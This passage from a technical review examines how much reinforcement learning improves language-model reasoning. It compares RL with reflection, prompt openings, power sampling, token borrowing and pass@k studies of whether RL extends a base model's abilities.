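| After SFT and RL | 73 | 84 | 64.9% | 8.8% |

Here the model improved because it fixed far more errors, even though it also changed slightly more correct answers to wrong ones. This is the opposite of SCoRe's result on maths. The untrained model also improved with reflection alone, and supervised fine-tuning on other models' corrections made it worse at revising.

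Fan and colleagues tested whether RL had improved the model's judgement by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a picture would pass the check. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random passing picture above a random failing one, was between 0.80 and 0.82 for the original, SFT and RL models. RL therefore barely changed how much information about correctness this probe could find, but the model became much better at turning its criticisms into successful edits.

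Before RL, the SFT model could already find a correct repair for 78% of the failing training pictures when given 16 attempts. RL made such repairs reliable in a single attempt, which fits the late-adjustment view well. The evidence about judgement is less complete, because a probe detects only what a simple formula can extract from the activity, and with an AUC of about 0.8, many pictures are still misjudged. Language models correcting their reasoning may not show the same pattern.

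### Another sample, or something like RL?

A model that ignored its first answer and drew another would gain nothing on average. In the three-response example, the first answer to the school question is right 40% of the time. An independent second draw replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of cases, and a wrong answer with a right one in 0.6 × 0.4, also 24%. Tao and colleagues saw something close to this on the maths task, where revision by four of the five models was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh.

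Combining several independent answers can improve accuracy without reflection, so reflection should beat a vote among the same number of answers. Models not trained to reflect have often failed this test. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems, which gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses gave 88.2%. Reasoning models, which check their work within a single answer, may not gain much from reflection either. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that their reflections mostly confirm the answer they have already reached and add little accuracy when the model is in use, though including reflections in training data does help.

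Reflection trained by RL has done better. Voting over 32 independent answers per problem raised the SCoRe model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Within the same sampling budget, drawing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Fan and colleagues compared their RL-trained reviser with a version of the model that was trained only to draw better pictures and that made four pictures and chose one. The reviser scored 84 and the other model 80. On the 62 descriptions for which four independent pictures from the original model had all failed, the reviser succeeded 60% of the time.

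Reflexion resembles RL most closely when its evaluator is reliable, because its gains then depend on feedback about success, even though its weights stay fixed. SCoRe and the image model are trained with RL. After training, they receive no reward and revise their outputs in the way that earlier rewards reinforced.

Unaided reflection by a frozen model is closer to RL if the model's own verdict acts as a reward, as it might on SAT problems. An experimenter could apply the false-reward test by reversing the verdict before the model revises. If the model still improved as much, the gain would have to come from something other than the verdict, such as the extra computation.

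## How much of the reasoning gain from RL can prompting and sampling recover?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, using a system prompt that set a format for the reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the format, and gave it no example solutions. During training, the model's responses became longer and more accurate, and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to a summary of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

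R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek therefore first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and then alternated RL with further supervised training. The examples seem to have improved the style more than the mathematics, since Nature Asia reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark where R1-Zero scored 77.9%.

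A habit that shows up after RL may have been there before. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports DeepSeek's view that its model learnt strategies such as checking its own work because RL rewarded correct answers. But the base model Olmo-3-7B could already check its work before RL. Wang and colleagues counted checking phrases, such as "let me double-check", in 2,000 of its responses for each of several openings. The phrases appeared in 97% of the responses that began with a blank line and "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To". The base model seldom wrote the opening that led to checking, and RL raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

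### Getting a base model to reason without training it

Researchers drew reasoning out of language models well before R1-Zero. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues did it by putting examples with written-out steps in the prompt. In 2024, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou did it without a special prompt, by changing how they chose tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Wang and Zhou also tried other first tokens and let the model continue from each, which uncovered step-by-step reasoning that greedy decoding had missed.

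Sophie Wang and colleagues simplified this to one fixed opening for every question, chosen without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was fairly likely to write, sampled 16 continuations from each on 30 training problems, and picked the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most often. For Qwen3-14B this was "Alright" with a comma, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 72% to 87%, about the level of a version trained with GRPO. With that opening, the model also matched the trained version on AIME 2024.

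Given the same preceding text, the base and RL versions of the models differed most over the first two tokens of a response and fairly little afterwards. Supplying the opening before any training improved Olmo about as much as 100 steps of GRPO and Qwen about as much as 50, and further training with the opening held fixed added little. The opening made Olmo's responses longer, but the added length doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced even longer responses and lower scores.

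So in these models, RL on a base model mostly made the model more likely to start with a good opening. But Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect may also be unusually strong in Olmo because its training data includes synthetic reasoning examples.

### Power sampling

An opening has to be found again for each model and prompt format. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a more general method. If RL mainly sharpens the base model, they reasoned, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly while it is running. Their target is the power distribution:

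p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, with α greater than 1

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for a complete response, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If one response is twice as likely as another, then with α = 4 it becomes 16 times as likely. Unlike the reward-tilted target, this one contains no information about which responses are right. (It can still be written as a KL-regularised target, by setting the reward to β(α − 1) log p(y), so the model is in effect rewarded for its own confidence.)

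The power distribution resembles low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that raises the probability of each next token to a power. But low temperature sharpens one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Karan and Du give an example with responses of two tokens, each of which is a or b. The base model gives ab a probability of 0.40, gives ba and bb 0.25 each, and never writes aa. (Their numbers add up to 0.90, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Take α = 2:

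- **Low temperature** adds up the responses that start with each token and then squares the totals. This gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b, so it starts with b 61% of the time.
- **Power sampling** squares each complete response and then adds. This gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for b, so it starts with a 56% of the time.

Power sampling therefore gives more weight to a first token with one likely continuation than to a first token with several unlikely ones. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where an early step that looks promising can leave the model with no good way to continue.

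Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. Sample the next 192 tokens from the base model at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the response so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the rewritten version with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] · [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]. Otherwise keep the old one.
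4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add another 192 tokens and start again.

The q terms are the probabilities of proposing each version from the other. They correct for the program proposing some rewrites more often than others. With enough repetitions, the responses would follow the power distribution exactly.

The method's main limit is that it favors the base model's most likely response even when that response is wrong. In the school question, the base model gives the wrong response C a probability of 0.6 and the right responses A and B 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these probabilities (α = 2) and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.78 for C, 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B, so the share of right answers falls from 40% to 22%. With α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, it falls to 6%. The algorithm also favors C. If it proposes complete responses from the base model and α is 2, it accepts every proposed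 move from A to C but only half of those from C to A.

However, the effect depends on the probability of each complete response, not the total for each answer. If the model spreads the same 0.6 over six wrong responses at 0.1 each, their squares add up to only 0.06, against 0.10 for A and B, and the share of right answers rises to 62%. Power sampling therefore helps when the model makes its mistakes in many ways and reaches the right answer in a few likely ones, but it makes a common misconception appear more often.

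### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models that they had trained by GRPO on MATH problems. Besides MATH-500, they used the programming benchmark HumanEval and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The figures are percentages correct:

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
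| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

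The Phi rows overstate how well power sampling compares with GRPO, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct also isn't a base model. The Qwen rows are more informative. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain for the first Qwen model and 86% for the second. On HumanEval it did better than GRPO, though the GRPO training used only mathematics. Its outputs also stayed more varied, and over several tries it solved more MATH-500 problems than the GRPO model.

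Much of the gain didn't need power sampling. Lowering the temperature, which adds no computation, recovered 67% and 54% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 by itself, while power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions of power sampling are faster. The one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only near tokens where the model is uncertain, and reports running up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler with similar accuracy.

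The method also may not work for the stated reason. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high α, Karan and Du's algorithm came close to accepting every more likely version and rejecting the rest. Another sampler, which runs many partial responses in parallel, ended with 64 responses that had only six distinct beginnings among them.

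Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method. They generated 16 low-temperature responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most likely and copied them. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this method, 70.6% with the parallel sampler, 63.1% with low temperature alone and 39.0% with plain sampling. So the gain may come from selecting likely text, and the exact target may make little difference.

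To test the target itself, they trained models towards the power distribution, using RL with the reward given above. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH-500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. But the base model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a response can be very likely just because it is short, and the exact target gives such responses more weight. The approximate samplers seem to have avoided this problem because they never reached their target.

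### Borrowing the RL model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several of these explanations on one pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, with no supervised stage. They tested the base and trained models on the 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME competitions, sampling 16 responses per problem, each at most 8,192 tokens long. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and they asked how much of this 9.3-point gain each change to the base model's output could recover.

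Power sampling gave no consistent gain. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding scored 13.3%. On the other three years it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling than without it.

The most successful method used both models at once. At each step the base and RL models read the same text, and a program compared their likeliest next tokens. If these were the same, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, the program used the RL model's token. They differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 in a typical response, and the base model wrote everything else. The table compares this with simpler changes:

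| What the program did | pass@1 | pass@16 | Share of RL's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Supplied the opening "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| Supplied the opening "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% | 17% |
| Supplied "Alright", then the base model's likeliest token wherever the two models differed | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| Borrowed the RL model's token wherever they differed | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
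| Used the RL model throughout | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The RL model usually begins with "Alright", which was also the first borrowed token in every response. Supplying this word recovered about a third of the gain. That figure is rather uncertain, because adding one more word of the RL model's usual opening halved the benefit, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs. The later borrowed tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 points on top of the same opening (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6).

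Part of that benefit could come from taking a likely token instead of a random one. The fourth row of the table shows the result of using the base model's most likely token at the same positions. This substitution recovered less than a third of what the later borrowed tokens added, so most of their benefit depended on the RL model's particular choices.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate these choices with an AIME problem that asks how many integer pairs (x, y), with both numbers between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 members. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The base model found the families but never checked for an overlap, and it missed the answer in all 16 attempts. With borrowed tokens, 10 of 16 responses were correct. In one of the correct responses, the RL model put "Wait" where the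 base model would have started a new heading, and the base model then wrote most of the check itself.

Automatically inserting "Wait" can make the base model less accurate. The RL model used the word 5.7 times per response on average, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted it whenever the base model began a new heading after a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Similar rules for the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining", also hurt performance, and a gentler rule that only made the prefix more likely didn't help. Wang and colleagues had found that inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's responses nearly doubled accuracy. Inserting it later, where it can interrupt sound reasoning, lowered accuracy below the level with no insertion.

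Reflective words were also a small part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues sorted the replacements in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, while opening and pause words, together with the "Re" prefix, made up under 3%. These percentages don't measure how much each replacement mattered, and a single "Wait" may affect the answer more than many changes of wording.

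### What the borrowed tokens show

The program in this experiment needed the RL model at every token, both to decide where to step in and to supply the word, so the 4% figure isn't evidence that the base model was nearly able to do this alone. Similarly, a weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on a few moves per game will play much better, but this doesn't show that the player could have found those moves.

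A small percentage of tokens can also carry a lot of information. If the base model had to choose between just two candidates at each of 250 positions, there would be about 10⁷⁵ possible combinations, though this overstates the difficulty of choosing well because most of those choices probably don't affect the answer. The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote next. Its responses averaged about 3,200 tokens without them and about 6,200 with them, close to the RL model's 6,500.

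Zhang and colleagues distinguish finding the positions where a choice matters from choosing well there. A small classifier could use the base model's uncertainty to find the positions where RL had changed the probabilities most, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. However, applying power sampling only at such positions gave a pass@1 of 9.8%, slightly below that of the untouched base model. Their negative results cover only the rules they tried, and a better rule might work without the RL model.

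These failures don't show that RL created a new ability, because the base model solved 30% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 tries, well above the 19.3% that the RL model solved in a single try. A program that could recognise right answers could therefore beat the RL model by picking from 16 base-model responses. The base model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which responses were right. RL used an answer check during training, and the trained model works without one. So the reward seems to have contributed information that sampling by likelihood couldn't supply on these problems.

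Borrowing tokens also preserved some of the variety that RL had removed. Over 16 responses, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings, the RL model 3.2, and the combination 9.7. With 256 tries per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, a difference of 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The base model solved 61.6%, and the combination's lead over it could be due to chance.

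A simple mixture of the two models doesn't explain this. When a program used the RL model for 92% of complete responses and the base model for the rest, pass@1 was the same as with borrowed tokens, but pass@256 was only 61.5%. The RL model's choices are therefore compatible with more variety than the RL model itself produces. The comparison counts attempts and not computation, though, and borrowing tokens means running both models for every token. (What performance over hundreds of tries says about the limits of RL is a separate question.)

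### Why the results differ

Karan and Du recovered nearly all of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 by power sampling, while Zhang and colleagues recovered nothing consistent on AIME. The most obvious explanation is that AIME problems are harder. Power sampling helps when the model's most likely responses are right, which is much more common on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found a small gain on MATH-500, of 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain came from getting the same problems right more reliably. With eight tries per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408.

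But those gains were only 18% to 27% of what RL achieved on MATH-500, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The baselines also differed. Karan and Du measured from the base model at full temperature, while Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their baseline already included some sharpening. If we measure Karan and Du's results from their low-temperature scores instead, the share of GRPO's gain that power sampling recovers drops from 87% to 61% for one Qwen model and from 86% to 70% for the other, so the different baselines explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

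Power sampling can also help on hard problems. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2026. It scored 3.2% at full temperature, 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with Karan and Du's sampler, and 10.3% with an improved sampler that rewrites from points where the model's uncertainty jumps. The improved sampler also usually beat best-of-n with the same number of tokens, which is some evidence against the view that simple selection does just as well.

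About half of the rise from 3.2% to 9.5% came from low temperature alone. The rest was about three percentage points, or one problem in a 30-problem competition. With eight responses per problem, Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison includes no RL-trained models, so we can't tell from it what share of an RL gain those three points would be.

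The limit on output length may also matter. Karan and Du allowed 3,072 tokens, and on MATH-500 their GRPO model wrote only slightly more than its base model (an average of 671 tokens against 600). In the AIME experiment, RL doubled the length of the responses. Selecting for likely text does little to encourage reasoning of that length, and long responses are harder to revise. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten revisions per block, so each block grew from 192 tokens to 512. Their sampler left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, against 12.2% with ordinary sampling, and 13.1% ended in repetition, against 6.7%. More revisions might have helped, although getting closer to the sampler's target could also cause the collapse towards short answers.

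The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 25 points on MATH-500 from power sampling, but it also gained 21 points from coin-toss rewards and 19 from an irrelevant prompt. Many kinds of intervention improve this model, so its results are weak evidence about other models.

Results on openings conflict in a similar way. Opening with "Alright" brought Qwen3-14B level with RL even on AIME 2024, but recovered only about a third of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 31,744 tokens and trained their comparison model on the fairly easy MATH problems, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a larger set. RL may change the opening first, and training on harder problems may then add the later choices that an opening can't recover, but neither paper tests this. All of these sampling experiments used models with 14 billion weights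 or fewer, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3-Base, so we can't tell from them how much of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% a better opening or sampler would have achieved.

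## Can reinforcement learning go beyond what the base model can do?

If RL only selects among things a base model can already do, it does much the same thing as a good prompt or a large batch of samples, and differs mainly in storing the result in the weights. If it can also produce abilities that no practical amount of prompting or sampling would bring out, a single label for all these methods would hide that difference.

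The AIME experiment with borrowed tokens suggested that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce. The RL-trained model had a large lead over its base model with one try per problem, but that lead disappeared at 256 tries.

### Base models overtake RL-trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues had already made this comparison on a larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained by GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. On six maths benchmarks, they sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem. The RL-trained models led with one try (k = 1), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the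 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual maths, though the starting models there had already had some post-training.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH, and followed both measures as training went on. The new problems are 821 others from the same set:

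| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, an RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved the same 19 and four others.

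By contrast, a Qwen base model that DeepSeek had trained on written solutions from R1, a stronger model, scored well above the original base model across the whole range of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, but that learning from a stronger model can raise that limit.

The paper's tables support this less uniformly than its conclusion suggests. All six RL algorithms compared on MATH-500 scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These differences amount to one to six problems, which is weak evidence that RL adds coverage and no evidence that it removes any. The clear losses came with longer training. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is odd if the penalty is meant to preserve variety.

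### What hundreds of tries can show

A high pass@k means that at least one of a model's k attempts often has the right final answer, but the reasoning behind that answer may still be wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but they do sometimes get the right answer by chance.

Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So luck doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead, although the AIME sample is tiny.

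Checking by hand is also harder than it sounds. One of the two base-model AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct is to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it arrives at the right answer, 73. Program tests are much harder to pass by accident, so the programming results are probably the more reliable evidence.

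No value of k separates what a model can do from what it can't, because the result depends on how many samples are drawn. Li and Liu's accessible support also depends on the sampling budget. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the samples. A user who gets only one response can't use the base model's extra coverage.

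Sampling noise can make two pass@k curves appear to cross. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so a curve looks smooth even when it is wrong. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public RL-trained models, requiring statistical evidence that the RL model beat its base model at some small k and did worse at a larger one. At the usual limits on response length, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

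The limit on response length can create or hide a crossing. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing for the RL-trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B with a limit of 8,000 tokens, unconvincing evidence of one at 16,000 and good evidence of one at 32,000. The model it was trained from writes longer responses, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of them, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's.

With the longest limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, DeepScaleR and another RL-trained model of the same size did fall behind their shared starting model, somewhere between 11 and 63 tries. For two models with 7 billion weights, the results didn't support a loss of coverage within 128 tries. Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096, while a version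 trained by SFT stayed ahead throughout. So some models do lose coverage after RL, but this isn't a general rule.

### How training can lose a solution

The KL-regularised target does not explain these losses. For any single question, it raises the total probability of the right answers, so it cannot lower pass@k at any k. But a real model uses the same weights for every question, so a change that helps on most questions can hurt on a few.

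*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as choosing among strategies with the same probabilities on every problem. Suppose a model uses algebra 80% of the time and trial and error 20% of the time. Algebra always solves four problems in five and never solves the fifth, while trial and error solves only the fifth. The pass@1 is 68% and the pass@16 is 99%. RL then raises the share of algebra to 99.9%, because algebra earns the reward more often. Pass@1 rises to 80%, but pass@16 falls to 80%, because the model almost never uses trial and error, which the fifth problem needs.

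Yang's measurements partly fit this picture. On average, RL made hard problems easier. Among problems that the starting model had solved just once in 128 or 256 tries, those that RL improved typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved. But the RL-trained model never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, and these accounted for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, it finished its reasoning normally and kept arriving at the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution as an opening.

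The starting model's success rate on a problem doesn't predict whether RL will raise or lower it. The starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RL, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

### Near misses and buried facts

Two studies from 2026 examined whether the untrained model could already do what RL had improved. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, analyzed small Qwen models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler features. They used the same set of features for the untrained model and every RL checkpoint so that they could follow each feature through training. Short RL runs mainly strengthened features for layout, such as paragraph breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer.

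They then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after RL. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is a fairly easy test for the selection view, because the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single tries.

Other results from the same study are more mixed. Worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. The prompt therefore recovered nearly all of the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about a third on MATH-500. When Du and colleagues continued a run for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from the untrained model's 30.0% to 40.8%, even when formatting errors weren't counted as wrong. They interpret this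 as a modest improvement in reasoning and a much larger one in presentation.

Factual questions are a cleaner test than maths problems, because a model can't work out a singer's date of birth if it never learned it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions immediately, without a chain of thought, for a reward of 1 or 0. They removed test questions about any fact that was also in the training set. Accuracy still rose by a relative 27% or so. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 21.4% to 34.1%.

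Before RL, the models could usually produce, within 256 samples, the facts that RL later made them more likely to give. Taking a majority vote over 32 samples helped very little, because a correct answer that appears rarely loses the vote. On SimpleQA, where the models scored 4% to 5% before RL, training brought no real improvement. These results suggest that RL made stored facts easier to retrieve but didn't add new ones.

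The most useful training questions were the ones the model seemed unable to answer. Questions it had failed to answer correctly in any of 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the gain from training on all the data. As the model kept sampling answers to these questions during training, it occasionally produced a right one, which the reward reinforced. The lack of a right answer in 128 samples therefore didn't mean that these facts were beyond what the model could learn to recall.

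### Longer runs and combined skills

Some results suggest that RL can go further. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the expansion was largest where the starting model was weak. ProRL's own model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test, but that test used competition maths, where the starting model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, was already fairly strong. Yang's test therefore limits ProRL's claim but doesn't refute it.

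*AuXSpec* describes a stronger counterexample. A model with 27 billion weights learned to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Within 256 tries, it solved 85.7% of 300 test problems after SFT and 96.3% after RL. The RL model solved more problems in eight tries than the SFT model did in 256. With 256 tries each, the RL model solved 33 problems (11%) that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model didn't. In the earlier work reviewed in *What Outcome RL Buys*, the share of problems that only the RL model solved was 0% to 1% on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. However, the gap in *AuXSpec* shrank from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, so some of it might disappear with thousands of tries.

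Another way to go beyond the base model is to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of text. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter. A model that knows both may still fail to work out that g(f("cat")) is "ttac". They found that RL taught models to combine such functions, including in combinations longer than any in the RL training. The skill also transferred to a different task in which the model had never practised combinations, provided it already knew that task's basic skills. According to Yuan and colleagues, next-token training on the same data produced neither result, which counts against the view that RL is just imitation of selected outputs.

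Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, report a similar result for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL-trained models generalised to puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on. The researchers tracked success separately for each solution structure, to distinguish learning to combine steps from learning to write longer solutions.

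In other experiments, RL added much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier SFT data included two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part alone.

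Differences in what was rewarded can explain most of these results. In *OMEGA*, the training problems never required both skills, so combining them was never rewarded, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations directly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern, in that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not reliably enough for the combined tasks. *Select and Improve* rewarded combinations and still failed without examples, which the paper describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a model with no experience of chaining almost never completed a chain of three or more parts, so there were almost no successes to reinforce.

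### Groups without a success

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because every advantage is then zero (though a KL term may still change the model). If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight answers per group, about one group in 13 is informative when the success rate is 1%, and about one in 125 when the rate is 0.1%.

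Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a training method around this problem in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question to find questions that the student model could barely solve or couldn't solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to a few of these questions. They trained the student on those solutions with SFT, then used GRPO on questions chosen for their difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, with 20 to 43 teacher solutions each time.

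Averaged over five models and three maths benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 cases in which an untrained model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases that the untrained model had solved, for a net gain of 188.

The teacher's solutions supplied part of this gain, but Cai and colleagues didn't test a version without them, so the size of their contribution is unknown. The −0.5 average for plain RLVR also covers a wide range of changes, from −18.2 to +24.4 points. For Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks and beat the curriculum on two of them. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was trained specifically for reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one try. Perhaps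 its responses were cut short or the grader couldn't find its answers. If so, some of the newly solved problems may reflect better formatting.

### The key and the hammer

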